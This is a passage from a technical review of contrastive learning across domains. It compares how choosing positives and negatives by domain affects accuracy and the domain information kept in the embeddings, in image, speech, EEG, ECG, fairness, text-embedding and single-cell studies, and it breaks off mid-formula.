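Jeon and colleagues argue that the positives and negatives in ordinary supervised contrastive learning have conflicting effects. The positives draw the domains together, while the negatives push away examples from other domains, so the domain can be identified from the embeddings. They also write that using this method directly for domain generalization lowers performance, but they give no figures.

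The altered copies come from a separate technique, feature stylisation, which changes an image's style inside the network. It splits the output of an early layer into a smooth part, which carries mostly texture, and a remainder, mostly shape. It then gives the smooth part a new mean and spread, drawn at random from a wider range than the batch covers, and adds the remainder back. A consistency loss trains the classifier to make similar predictions for the original and the copy.

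Because the method has several parts, the ablation on PACS is more informative than the final score. All versions used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet.

| Training | Sketches | Average of four test styles |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 68.81% | 79.83% |
| Classifier also trained on stylised copies | 77.52% | 83.95% |
| Stylised copies with consistency loss | 79.30% | 84.75% |
| Stylised copies with contrastive loss | 73.75% | 82.48% |
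| Stylised copies with both losses | 81.19% | 85.86% |

Stylisation accounts for about 4 of the 6 points gained. Adding the contrastive loss to stylisation and the consistency loss raised the average score by 1.1 points and the score on sketches by 1.9. Without the consistency loss, the contrastive version did worse than training the classifier on the stylised copies.

None of these versions used ordinary supervised contrast, so the 1.1 points measure the benefit of adding a contrastive loss. The experiment doesn't show how much of that benefit comes from dropping the other-domain negatives.

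On Office-Home, the complete method reached 66.20%, compared with 60.51% for the baseline and 65.63% for the best competing method. Jeon and colleagues published no ablation for this dataset, so the effects of stylisation and the contrastive loss can't be separated.

### Positives only from other domains

Guo and Lovell (2023), in *Domain-aware Triplet loss in Domain Generalization*, go further by excluding positives from the anchor's domain. They use the triplet loss, which compares one anchor $a$ with one positive $p$ and one negative $n$:

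$$\ell = \max\left(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m\right)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two embeddings and $m$ is a margin. The loss reaches zero once the negative is at least $m$ farther from the anchor than the positive is. The positive has the anchor's class but comes from another domain, and the negative has another class but comes from the anchor's domain. Detecting style therefore raises the loss, as it does in the looser form.

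They started from the embeddings of a network pretrained on ImageNet. When they plotted PACS images after a single training step, the images separated clearly by domain instead of by class. They wanted to break up these domain clusters, and argued that ordinary triplets might preserve them by pairing positives within a domain and negatives across domains.

Their ablation compares against ordinary class-based pairs, which the stylisation experiment does not do. The figures are averages over three runs with a ResNet-50, which is larger than a ResNet-18.

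| Training on PACS | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 84.6% |
| Batch normalisation of the embeddings added | 84.2% |
| Ordinary triplet loss also added | 85.9% |
| Domain-aware triplet loss instead | 87.3% |

Choosing pairs by domain as well as class added 1.4 points, and the gain was largest on paintings, at 2.7 points. But this rule changes both the positives and the negatives, so the gain could come from either. The ordinary triplet loss also helped, by 1.7 points, so contrast based only on class labels doesn't always harm domain generalization.

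The triplet loss was difficult to train. On VLCS, it didn't converge unless Guo and Lovell scaled every embedding to length 1, but the same scaling reduced accuracy on PACS from 87.3% to 83.6%. They also found that the distances between positives failed to converge even when both examples came from the same domain, so using strict positives would not have solved this problem.

### Finding the domain through a model's mistakes

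The same pair rule can work without domain labels. *Correct-n-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) infers a spurious attribute, such as the background of a photo, from an ordinary classifier's predictions. If nearly all water birds in the training data appear on water, the classifier tends to label any bird on water a water bird, so its prediction depends more on the background than on the bird.

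The method has two stages:

1. Train an ordinary classifier with strong regularisation or early stopping, so that it doesn't memorise the labels, and save its prediction for every training image.
2. Train a new network with a supervised contrastive loss and a classification loss. The positives have the anchor's class but a different prediction. The negatives have a different class but the anchor's prediction.

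For a water bird on water, the positives are water birds that the first classifier misclassified as land birds, mostly because they appear on land. The negatives are land birds that it misclassified as water birds, mostly because they appear on water. The predictions come either from the classifier's own output or from clustering its last hidden layer, and clustering worked better.

A theoretical result explains why the positives should differ in the spurious attribute. A group is a combination of class and attribute, such as water birds on land. For class $y$, let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{wg}}(y)$ be the loss on its worst group, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}}(y)$ its average loss, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(y)$ the largest average distance between the embeddings of any two of its groups. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

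$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{wg}}(y) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}}(y) \le B\,C_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(y) + \max_{g} C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\log(|\mathcal{G}_y|/\delta)}{n_g}}$$

$B$ limits the size of the classifier's weights, $C_1$ limits how quickly the loss can change with the classifier's output, and $C_2$ is the largest possible loss. $\mathcal{G}_y$ is the set of groups in the class, and $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. If the groups are large and their embeddings lie close together, the worst group's loss can't be much higher than the average. Strict positives never pair examples from groups that differ in the attribute, so they don't directly reduce the distance between those groups' embeddings.

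The researchers tested the method on four datasets. The digit data has five classes and five colours, and 99.5% of the training images have their class's usual colour. In Waterbirds, 95% of the birds appear on their usual background. The task in CelebA is to predict whether a celebrity is blond, and only 6% of the blond celebrities are men. The task in CivilComments is to predict whether a comment is toxic, and the attribute is whether it mentions a demographic group.

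The table gives accuracy on the worst group, averaged over three runs. Just Train Twice also uses a first classifier, but only to find misclassified examples and give them more weight in a second round of training. Group DRO minimises the loss on the worst group and needs the true attribute labels.

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | Just Train Twice | Correct-n-Contrast | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
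| Coloured digits | 0.0% | 74.5% | 77.4% | 78.5% |
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 83.8% | 88.5% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 47.7% | 81.5% | 88.8% | 88.9% |
| CivilComments | 58.6% | 69.3% | 68.9% | 69.8% |

Correct-n-Contrast came within 0.9 points of Group DRO on average, without using attribute labels. Overall accuracy fell in three of the four cases, from 97.3% to 90.9% on Waterbirds, 94.9% to 89.9% on CelebA and 92.1% to 81.7% on CivilComments. Accuracy often falls like this when a model stops relying on a correlation that holds for most of the test data.

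With the true attribute labels, Correct-n-Contrast did slightly better than Group DRO on all three image datasets, but errors in the labels can greatly reduce its accuracy. On the coloured digits, replacing 1% of the colour labels at random lowered accuracy on the worst group from 80.6% to 76.5%, and replacing 10% lowered it to 61.3%. Only 0.5% of the training images have an unusual colour, so even 1% noise can create more false examples of unusual colours than there are real ones. The first classifier identified the attribute correctly in 94.7% of the bird photos and 84.0% of the celebrity photos, which was accurate enough to produce the results in the table.

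The researchers also varied the pair rule in the second stage. In this experiment, the positives and negatives change separately.

| Positives | Negatives | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same class | Different class | 62.3% | 61.5% |
| Same class, different prediction | Different class | 82.2% | 79.2% |
| Same class, different prediction | Same prediction, any class | 86.1% | 75.0% |
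| Same class, different prediction | Different class, same prediction | 88.5% | 88.8% |

Changing only the positives of ordinary supervised contrast raised accuracy by about 20 points on Waterbirds and 18 on CelebA. Also restricting the negatives to examples that share the anchor's prediction added another 6 and 10 points. The weak result in the top row fits the calculation for skewed data, where ordinary supervised contrast rewards style.

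But the pair rule also makes rare groups appear much more often in the batches, because for a common type of anchor, such as a water bird on water, both the positives and the negatives come from rare groups. The classification loss covers all the images in a batch, so rare groups carry more weight there too. Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to misclassified examples without any contrastive loss, reached 83.8% on Waterbirds and 81.5% on CelebA, slightly higher on both than the version that changed only the positives. Rebalancing could therefore explain much of the gain.

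The ablation doesn't include the strict form either. In that form, positives would share the anchor's prediction, so a water bird on water would have other water birds on water as positives and land birds on water as negatives.

### Are negatives necessary?

Kim, Park and colleagues (2021), in *SelfReg*, keep the positives and drop the negatives altogether. They argue that negatives make training unstable unless the batch contains useful ones, which is often difficult to ensure. For each example, the program picks another example of the same class at random from the batch, whatever its domain, and reduces the squared distance between them:

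$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert z_i - h(z_j)\right\rVert^2$$

Here $z_j$ is the randomly chosen partner of $z_i$, $h$ is a small extra network, and $N$ is the batch size. With three equally common domains, about two thirds of the pairs would cross domains. A second loss replaces the partner with a blend of two examples of the class. The method applies both losses to the embeddings and to the classifier's outputs before it converts them to probabilities.

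Without the negatives used in contrastive learning, the embeddings can collapse, meaning that they all become equal. The additional network helps to prevent this. The classification loss also discourages it, because the classifier couldn't distinguish the classes from identical embeddings.

On PACS, an ordinary ResNet-18 averaged 81.12% over 20 runs. Making the classifier's outputs similar for examples of the same class raised this to 82.62%, which was most of the eventual gain. Matching the embeddings too gave 82.75%, and adding blending and the additional network gave 83.05%. Two changes to the training procedure then raised the average to 83.62%.

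The improvement was less consistent on DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's collection of seven benchmarks. SelfReg averaged 67.3%, compared with 66.6% for an ordinary classifier. It added 1.4 points on Office-Home and 1.9 on DomainNet, but only 0.1 on PACS. CORAL, which matches the statistics of embeddings across domains without contrastive pairs, averaged 67.5%.

These results show that matching same-class examples can help even without a rule for choosing negatives. They don't show that positives from different domains work better than positives from the same domain, because Kim, Park and colleagues didn't test a version that kept each pair within one domain.

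### Ranking pairs by class and domain

Another way to use both labels is to rank all types of pairs. In a 2025 conference paper, Wei, Li and colleagues, in *Indirect Alignment and Relationships Preservation for Domain Generalization*, argue that forcing examples from different domains to match can distort their features and lead to overfitting. They want similarity to decrease in the following order:

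| Compared with a dog photo | Class | Domain | Desired similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another dog photo | Same | Same | Highest |
| Dog cartoon | Same | Different | Second |
| Elephant photo | Different | Same | Third |
| Elephant cartoon | Different | Different | Lowest |

The method learns one representative vector, called a proxy, for each combination of class and domain, so that it does not have to compare every image with every other. Three triplet losses enforce the order, with margins of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 between successive levels.

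This order conflicts with the reason for restricting negatives. If the embeddings contained no domain information, an elephant photo and an elephant cartoon would be equally similar to the dog photo, so the loss for the last two levels would stay at 0.1 or more. The encoder can reduce this loss by encoding style. The method therefore trains the encoder to push examples that differ in both class and domain furthest away, although Jeon and colleagues drop exactly these pairs.

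A second loss compares how similar the classes are to each other in each domain. If dogs resemble horses more than guitars in photos, the same should be true in cartoons. The loss also compares how similar the domains are to each other within each class, and that pattern should be the same for every class. Comparing classes can't correct separate rotations of the domains, because it uses only similarities within each domain. But the ranking ties the domains together, because it requires the proxy for dog photos to be closer to the proxy for dog cartoons than to the proxy for elephant photos.

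On PACS with a ResNet-50, the baseline scored 87.4%. The ranking losses alone raised this to 88.7%, the second loss alone to 88.1%, and both together to 89.3%. With the ranking losses alone, accuracy on cartoons fell from 84.2% to 82.6%, while paintings and sketches each gained more than 3 points. Evidently, an encoder can improve on unseen domains even when training encourages it to keep some domain information.

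The experiment doesn't show that the lowest level of the ranking is useful. Wei and colleagues didn't remove that level on its own, and they report that changing its margin had little effect. The improvement may come from the levels above, which separate classes and link domains, as the looser form does.

In their comparison with other methods, ordinary supervised contrast scored 88.1% on PACS and 70.6% on Office-Home, while an ordinary classifier scored 85.5% and 67.6%. This seems to contradict Jeon and colleagues' claim that supervised contrast lowers performance. However, SWAD, a method that averages a network's weights over many training steps, had the same two scores without a contrastive loss. If the figures for supervised contrast include weight averaging, which is unclear, the contrastive loss itself added nothing on these two datasets.

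### The nearest test of the two forms

None of the six papers in this section directly compares the strict and looser forms. A direct comparison would keep the negatives within the anchor's domain and change only the source of the positives. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* comes closest, with an experiment that changes the positives but draws negatives from all domains.

Its method, DCCL, aims for intra-class connectivity. A class is well connected if a chain of similar embeddings links its images across domains. To measure this, the researchers link any two images of a class whose embeddings are closer than a threshold, and find the lowest threshold that connects all the images. They subtract the average distance between images from this threshold and divide by the standard deviation of the distances, so lower values mean better connectivity. On PACS, the average over classes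 was 0.54 for a pretrained network and 1.37 after ordinary training on the source domains. On Office-Home, the values were 0.49 and 2.85.

Fine-tuning can therefore break links that the pretrained network had. To restore these links, DCCL uses positives from other domains and stronger colour changes. It also uses the pretrained network's embedding of an image as another positive, and trains a small generative network to reconstruct the pretrained features.

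An artificial example shows why positives made from the same image may not be enough. In it, an encoder separates two classes perfectly in the training domain and reaches the lowest possible contrastive loss, yet assigns every example from a new domain to the wrong class. With stronger augmentation, which makes examples of a class overlap across the two domains, the corresponding encoder classifies the new domain perfectly.

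They compared different sources of positives on Office-Home, using a ResNet-50.

| Positives | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No contrastive loss | 70.6% |
| Another view of the same image | 68.9% |
| Same class, anchor's domain | 70.4% |
| Same class, any domain | 71.8% |
| Same class, other domains only | 71.9% |

Limiting positives to the anchor's domain reduced accuracy by 1.4 points and removed the benefit of the contrastive loss. Excluding that domain made almost no difference compared with allowing all domains. These results favour positives from other domains, at least when negatives are pooled. The drop to 68.9% came from using another view of the same image as the positive, so it isn't evidence against ordinary supervised contrast, which uses same-class images as positives.

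The experiment is weaker evidence about the strict form than it first appears, because it draws positives from the anchor's domain and negatives from every domain, the combination that rewards style most in the calculation above. Restricting the negatives too would remove this reward, and accuracy might then recover. Another experiment is needed to show whether positives from other domains still help once style no longer separates positives from negatives.

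The advantage of positives from other domains may also depend on the method's other components. DCCL's cross-domain contrast and stronger augmentation together added 1.2 points over training without a contrastive loss, but only 0.4 points (from 73.1% to 73.5%) when the method already used the pretrained embeddings and the generative network. On VLCS, they added 0.6 points to the otherwise complete method.

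For a new project with class and domain labels, the looser form is the more reasonable starting point. It removes the reward for separating domains and also trains the encoder to match them, though only for classes that appear in more than one domain. The strict version is easy to run as a control because it needs only one more condition in the code, to exclude positives from other domains.

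## What happens with speech, biosignals, text and other pooled data?

In the image benchmarks, the domain is usually a visual style. In recordings of speech, brain activity or heartbeats, it is usually a person, and in large collections of text or cell measurements, it is the dataset or laboratory each example came from. Drawing negatives from the anchor's own domain made the domain harder to predict from the embeddings in the cases where researchers measured this. The effect on accuracy has varied much more, from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7.

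### Speech from 251 speakers

In a speech recording, the words change from moment to moment while the voice stays much the same, so an encoder can use the voice to tell which segments come from the same recording.

Tsai, Ma and colleagues used 100 hours of English audiobook readings from LibriSpeech, made up of 28,538 recordings by 251 people. Their encoder turns each short stretch of sound into an embedding, and a small transformer summarises the recording up to a given moment. This summary is the anchor, and the positive is the embedding of a later moment. The loss averages InfoNCE over several later moments. In the ordinary version, the negatives come from other recordings, so most have a different voice from the anchor.

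The researchers restricted the negatives in two ways. When they conditioned on the speaker, each training step used recordings of one person, and the next step used another person's. When they conditioned on the recording, every negative was another moment from the anchor's recording, which lasts about 13 seconds on average. These negatives have the same speaker as the anchor, and usually the same microphone and room.

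After training, one linear classifier predicted the speaker and another predicted the phoneme (the speech sound at a given moment). Weak-Conditional InfoNCE changes only the negatives, while Conditional InfoNCE also gives the scoring function the identity of the speaker or recording.

| Negatives from | Loss | Phoneme accuracy | Speaker accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other recordings, any speaker | InfoNCE | 63.6% | 93.4% |
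| Same speaker | Weak-Conditional | 63.8% | 72.0% |
| Same speaker | Conditional | 64.3% | 71.2% |
| Same recording | Weak-Conditional | 64.2% | 72.3% |
| Same recording | Conditional | 64.5% | 71.6% |

Switching to same-speaker negatives, with no other change to the loss, raised phoneme accuracy by 0.2 points, hardly more than the reported uncertainty of 0.12. The best version gained 0.9 points. Speaker information probably did little harm before the switch, since a linear classifier can ignore features of the voice if other features identify the sound.

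Speaker accuracy fell by more than 20 points in every version. But 71% is still far above the roughly 0.4% expected from guessing among 251 people. Negatives from the same recording removed no more speaker information than negatives from the same speaker. This makes sense because each recording has only one speaker, so both kinds of negatives hold the speaker constant.

It's unclear how far the phoneme result applies to new voices. Tsai, Ma and colleagues say they evaluated on LibriSpeech's separate test set, but a classifier trained to identify 251 people can only be scored on recordings of those people. If the phoneme test also used those speakers, it didn't measure performance on an unseen domain.

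### Brain and heart recordings from new people

In *Subject-Aware Contrastive Learning for Biosignals*, Cheng, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested on new people. Their first experiment used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Volunteers imagined closing the right fist, the left fist or both fists, or moving both feet. Signals vary with the person and the placement of the electrodes, so an encoder can tell many recordings apart without learning anything about movement.

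The encoder took in two seconds of signal from 64 electrodes and was trained on data from 90 people. Each anchor and its positive were two altered versions of the same stretch of signal. Blanking out part of the stretch was the most useful alteration. Used alone, it raised accuracy on the four movements by 10.9 points over training with no alterations. As in MoCo, the negatives were stored embeddings from a momentum encoder.

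Cheng and colleagues compared this pooled method with two others. One draws negatives only from the anchor's person, so the encoder has to separate different moments in that person's recordings. The other keeps pooled negatives and adds an adversarial classifier $C$, which predicts the person from the embedding $h_i$. The encoder minimises

$$\ell_i + \lambda r_i, \qquad r_i = -\log\left(1 - C_{s_i}(h_i)\right)$$

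where $C_{s_i}(h_i)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct person, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. If the classifier is 90% sure of the right person, the penalty is 2.30. If it gives that person a probability of one in 90, the penalty is only 0.01.

The table gives averages over ten runs with a frozen encoder. In the first test, a linear classifier trained on data from the original 90 people classified the movements of 16 new people. In the second, a linear classifier trained on three quarters of the new people's data classified the rest, as if each user had first calibrated the device. The last column shows how often a linear classifier correctly identified which of the 16 people a signal came from.

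| Encoder | Four movements, new people | Four movements, after calibration | Identifying the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 36.3% | 32.9% | 55.9% |
| Pooled contrast | 49.4% | 46.6% | 88.6% |
| Same-person negatives | 49.9% | 46.4% | 68.4% |
| Pooled contrast with adversarial penalty | 49.8% | 50.3% | 73.0% |

Same-person negatives made people much harder to identify, but identification accuracy was still 68.4%, compared with 55.9% for a network with random weights and 6% for guessing. On new people, these negatives raised movement accuracy by only 0.5 points, which is within the variation between runs. The adversarial penalty did no better in that test. Cheng and colleagues think that 90 people already provided enough variety for the classifier to handle new ones.

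After calibration, the adversarial encoder was 3.7 points better than pooled contrast, while same-person negatives brought no improvement. The adversarial penalty also helped when labels came from few people. With labels from four people, the adversarial encoder did about as well as a network trained from scratch with labels from 16. By the time about 64 people had labelled data, it was no longer better than pooled contrast.

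Same-person negatives did best when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network on the labels instead of freezing the encoder. On the four movements, accuracy on new people was 53.9%, compared with 52.6% for pooled contrast, 52.8% for the adversarial encoder and 50.6% for training from scratch. The 1.3-point gain over pooled contrast is larger than the variation between runs. The gain was 0.5 points with only two movements, and there was no gain on the four movements after calibration.

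The second experiment used electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The researchers trained classifiers on 22 recordings and tested them on 22 from other people. One task was to recognise types of heartbeat, and the other was to recognise longer rhythms, such as atrial fibrillation. Normal beats are much more common than abnormal ones, so the table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of each class's accuracy.

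| Encoder | Heartbeats | Rhythms | Identifying the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled contrast | 66.3% ± 6.2 | 49.4% ± 3.4 | 84.7% |
| Same-person negatives | 65.1% ± 6.1 | 46.0% ± 3.7 | 81.6% |
| Adversarial penalty, λ = 1 | 64.3% ± 7.9 | 49.7% ± 3.3 | 76.1% |
| Adversarial penalty, λ = 0.1 | 68.6% ± 6.0 | 51.0% ± 4.4 | 79.0% |
| Adversarial penalty, λ = 0.01 | 69.8% ± 5.5 | 52.3% ± 5.9 | 82.9% |
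| Adversarial penalty, λ = 0.001 | 63.5% ± 4.4 | 52.4% ± 4.3 | 83.7% |

Using negatives from the same person lowered accuracy on both tasks, by 1.2 points for heartbeats and 3.4 for rhythms. The best adversarial encoders removed very little information about the person, and they outperformed pooled contrast by less than the variation between runs.

Cheng and colleagues explain that in the heart recordings, a person's characteristics are closely related to the classes, which are spread unevenly between people. If someone has atrial fibrillation throughout a recording, every negative from that person also shows it, so the loss doesn't train the encoder to distinguish atrial fibrillation from a normal rhythm. The imagined-movement data don't have this problem because every volunteer performed all four movements.

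Same-person negatives again gave better results after fine-tuning. Starting from the encoder trained with them gave 93.2% overall accuracy on heartbeats, compared with 91.9% for training from scratch. About 89% of the test beats are normal, however, so labelling every beat normal would come close to both figures. The F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases detected, rose from 89.2 to 92.4 for abnormal beats that start in the ventricles but fell from 46.7 to 43.8 for those that start above them.

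### Age and gender in personal records

Some applications aim to keep a sensitive attribute out of the embeddings even if it would help the later task. Tsai, Ma and colleagues tested this on three tables of personal records. German credit has 1,000 people, and the task is to predict, without relying on age group, who receives credit. Adult has 48,842 people, and the task is to predict, without relying on gender, who earns more than $50,000 a year. Health Heritage has 60,000 patients in 18 groups by age and gender, and the task is to predict an index of mortality.

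The anchor is a person's record and the positive is the embedding of that record. In the conditional versions, the negatives are embeddings of records from other people with the same attribute value, such as other women if the person is a woman. Every method, including ordinary InfoNCE, also had to keep the mutual information between the embeddings and the attribute below 0.1, so the results show only the effect of adding conditioning to that limit.

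MIFR and L-MIFR are earlier methods that are also designed to give high conditional mutual information under this limit. They reconstruct the record from the embedding and the attribute, without negatives, and differ in how they enforce the limit. The parity gap in the table is the difference in average predictions between the two groups, so lower is fairer. AUC measures how well the predictions rank people, with 0.5 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking.

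| Method | German credit, gap | German credit, AUC | Adult, gap | Adult, AUC | Health Heritage, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| MIFR | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| L-MIFR | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Weak-Conditional InfoNCE | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Conditional InfoNCE | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

On Adult, conditioning cut the gap between men and women from 0.23 to 0.06 and improved the predictions. One possible reason is that ordinary InfoNCE rewards the encoder for recording gender while another part of the objective limits how much it can record, and the conditional versions avoid this conflict by removing the reward.

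L-MIFR achieved nearly the same result without comparing people with each other, so most of the improvement on Adult seems to come from the conditional objective in general, not the choice of negatives. The results on German credit are weak evidence for any of the methods, because its test set has only 100 people and a difference of 0.06 in AUC could easily arise by chance.

On Adult, the mutual information between the embeddings and gender was 0.09 for ordinary InfoNCE, 0.07 for the weak-conditional version and 0.06 for the conditional one. MIFR exceeded the intended limit, at 0.13. These differences are much smaller than those in the parity gap, so a small amount of remaining information can apparently have a large effect on a classifier's decisions.

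### Three image datasets in one encoder

Pooling several datasets gives an encoder more images to learn from, but it also lets the encoder use the source dataset as a shortcut. Tsai, Ma and colleagues combined CIFAR-10, which has small photos in ten classes, with Tiny ImageNet, which has slightly larger ones in 200 classes, and SUN 397, which has scenes in 397 categories. They trained a ResNet-50 without labels, then fitted a separate linear classifier for each dataset and tested it on that dataset's test images.

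| Training | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | SUN 397 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE on one dataset | 92.67% | 53.42% | 70.89% |
| InfoNCE on all three, pooled negatives | 91.13% | 50.38% | 68.23% |
| Weak-Conditional InfoNCE on all three | 94.23% | 57.01% | 74.23% |
| Conditional InfoNCE on all three | 93.54% | 57.46% | 74.62% |

Compared with training on one dataset, adding the other two lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 3 points when negatives were pooled, but raised it by 1.6 to 3.6 points when Weak-Conditional InfoNCE was used with negatives from a single dataset. Weak-Conditional InfoNCE outperformed pooled contrast by 3.1 points on CIFAR-10, 6.6 on Tiny ImageNet and 6.0 on SUN 397. These are among the largest gains from restricting negatives in any of the experiments, but the two methods differ in more than this restriction.

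Each pooled batch contained 320 images from each dataset, while each conditional batch contained 960 from one. If every image supplied two crops, as in SimCLR, an anchor had 638 negatives from its own dataset in the pooled case and 1,918 in the conditional case. Masking the other datasets' images in the pooled batches would have kept this number at 638 and isolated the effect of removing those datasets. Single-dataset batches also change the statistics that the ResNet-50's many batch normalisation layers use.

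Conditional InfoNCE also had the advantage of a separate small network for each dataset between the encoder and the loss. Weak-Conditional InfoNCE used one network for all datasets and did about equally well, so the separate networks can't explain the gain.

The comparison with training on one dataset is cleaner in one respect, because that training also used batches of 960 images from a single dataset, so its negatives already met the restriction. The improvement over it suggests that the encoder learned something useful from the other datasets once it no longer had to tell them apart.

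None of this shows that the encoder would work on a fourth dataset. The separate classifiers also hide any problem with rotations, since each classifier can adapt to its own dataset's embeddings. That separate adaptation would not be possible in an application that needs a single classifier for all the datasets.

### Text from 29 sources

Text-embedding models turn passages into vectors so that a program can search for relevant documents by similarity. Their training data combine forum posts, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and other texts that differ in length, format and vocabulary. If a question from a cooking forum has a recipe as its positive and abstracts of physics papers as negatives, the encoder can find the recipe without understanding the question.

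In *Nomic Embed*, Nussbaum, Morris and colleagues (2024) train a model with 137 million parameters and fill every batch from one source to avoid comparing texts from different sources. They collected 470 million pairs of related texts from 29 datasets. They kept a pair only if its document was among the two closest matches for its query in a sample of a million, which left about 235 million pairs. Each batch contains 16,384 pairs from one dataset. The loss is InfoNCE from query to document, so each query has one positive and 16,383 negatives.

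The stated purpose of this rule is "to discourage the model learning source-specific shortcuts". If the 29 datasets were equally large, a mixed batch would contain only about 565 negatives from the query's own dataset, and the encoder could reject most of the others by recognising their source. In a single-source batch, all 16,383 negatives are useful for learning what the texts mean.

The rule probably also prevents a shortcut that the training method would otherwise introduce. The program adds a short prefix to each text that indicates its task, such as search or clustering. In a mixed batch, an encoder could reject a document just because its prefix was for the wrong task. If all pairs in a dataset have the same task, the prefixes in a batch from that dataset don't help the encoder reject documents.

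Nussbaum and colleagues use the same rule when they fine-tune the model on 1.6 million pairs from labelled datasets, with batches of 256. Each query also gets seven hard negatives. For the search datasets, these come from the 20 documents in the same collection that another model scores as most similar to the query, excluding the correct one.

The main text doesn't compare single-source batches with mixed ones, so the model's results don't show whether the rule helps. The model scored 62.39 on MTEB, a benchmark of 56 datasets, slightly above OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small (62.26) and below BGE-base (63.6), an open model of similar size. A version with "ablated" in its name scored 61.36. Its fine-tuning left out three sources of training data but still used single-source batches.

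Text search can also require similarities that are comparable across sources, since a user may search forum posts, news and papers at the same time. The contrastive loss doesn't ensure this because it never compares a query with a document from another source. The image experiment could not reveal this problem because it used separate classifiers. The model's earlier training on general text may supply enough common structure, but a benchmark would test this only if some of its searches covered several kinds of text at once.

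### Cells from different laboratories

Single-cell RNA sequencing estimates how active each gene is in each of thousands of cells. Biologists use embeddings of these measurements to identify cell types and follow how cells develop. Experiments done on different days or in different laboratories produce systematically different measurements, a problem known as batch effects. A "batch" here is a group of cells processed together in the laboratory, not a training batch.

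*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes a SimCLR-style approach that uses cells in place of images. If the cells in a training batch come from several laboratories, the encoder can separate many of them by their batch effects.

*Revealing a coherent cell-state landscape across single-cell datasets with CONCORD* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by changing how CONCORD fills each training batch. Its sampler favours cells from the same dataset, so most comparisons are within one dataset. It also favours cells that resemble each other, which gives the encoder hard negatives. Tsai, Li and colleagues treat hard-negative sampling as another form of conditional contrast, in which the examples share an approximate position in embedding space. In these terms, CONCORD conditions on both the dataset and the embedding.

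In the preprint's abstract, the researchers say that the preference for one dataset corrects batch effects and that hard negatives reveal finer biological differences. They also claim to outperform existing methods with a network that has a single hidden layer. Such a small network may also help align the datasets, because it has limited capacity to process each one differently.

CONCORD's overall performance can't show how much each kind of sampling contributes. One comparison in the paper, which RNA-Seq Blog reproduces, contrasts uniform sampling with hard-negative sampling on simulated data with four cell states. It tests the effect of hard negatives, but not the effect of preferring one dataset when sampling.

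Removing batch effects can also remove real biological differences. *CLAIRE* (Yan, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off in earlier contrastive methods between mixing cells from different batches and preserving real differences between cells. This trade-off depends partly on the choice of domain. If one laboratory studied only healthy tissue and another only tumours, contrast within each dataset would do little to train the encoder to distinguish healthy tissue from tumours.

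*A consensus atlas of human brain development defines cell type-specific maturation trajectories* used CONCORD to embed cells from many studies, defining the domain as the combination of study, age and brain region. This trains the encoder to distinguish cell types within each combination, but encoding age or region does much less to lower the training loss, even though both are biologically meaningful. That suits an overview of cell types. To measure how cells mature with age, the researchers applied a separate tool directly to the gene measurements, so they didn't need the embeddings to preserve age.

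The same problem arises with microscope images of cells treated with different chemicals. *Integrating chemical structures as treatments improves representations of microscopy images* combines images from several institutions, where differences between microscopes can hide the effect of a treatment. Its contrastive method, PaCLR, chooses positives and negatives using each image's treatment and microscopy batch. This allows a more precise choice than the dataset label alone, because two images can share a treatment without sharing a microscope.

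## Is the loss of domain information what produces the gain?

Same-domain negatives usually make the domain harder to read from the embeddings, and accuracy on new data sometimes rises as well. The speech results give reason to doubt that the loss of domain information causes the gain in accuracy, because speaker recognition fell by more than 20 points while phoneme accuracy barely changed. In an experiment by Lewis and colleagues, strict same-domain negatives removed nearly all the domain information that a linear probe could find, yet accuracy on an unseen domain fell.

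### Threes and fives in four colours

The task is to tell handwritten threes from fives. The training digits are red or blue, the test digits are green, and purple digits are for choosing settings such as the temperature. Each colour is a domain. Within a domain, each digit's colour varies randomly around the domain's average, with a standard deviation of 50 on a scale from 0 to 255. Lewis and colleagues first presented this work at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023.

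The researchers trained a small convolutional network without labels on 6,930 red and blue digits, using cropping and blurring to make the positives. They left out SimCLR's colour changes, which would have directly removed the difference between the domains. They then trained a linear classifier on 69 labelled digits, 1% of the training set, and averaged the results over five runs.

The classifier was right on 78.4% of green digits with pooled negatives and 72.8% with negatives only from the anchor's colour. The restriction also lowered the accuracy of the domain probe, which classifies digits as red or blue, from 68.8% to 49.6%, about the level of guessing. On new red and blue digits, the same-domain encoder did slightly better, with 89.6% against 88.0%. The restriction therefore reduced accuracy only when the colour changed, and didn't damage the encoder's general ability to recognise digits.

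### A lower temperature for the anchor's domain

Lewis and colleagues' own method keeps negatives from both colours but gives more weight to those that seem to come from the anchor's domain. A linear classifier estimates each example's domain from its embedding. The method turns these estimates into $w_{ij}$, the probability that anchor $i$ and negative $j$ share a domain, and sets a separate temperature for each pair:

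$$\tau_{ij} = \max\left(\tau_\alpha + \tau_\beta\left(\frac{1}{N_D} - w_{ij}\right),\; \tau_{\min}\right)$$

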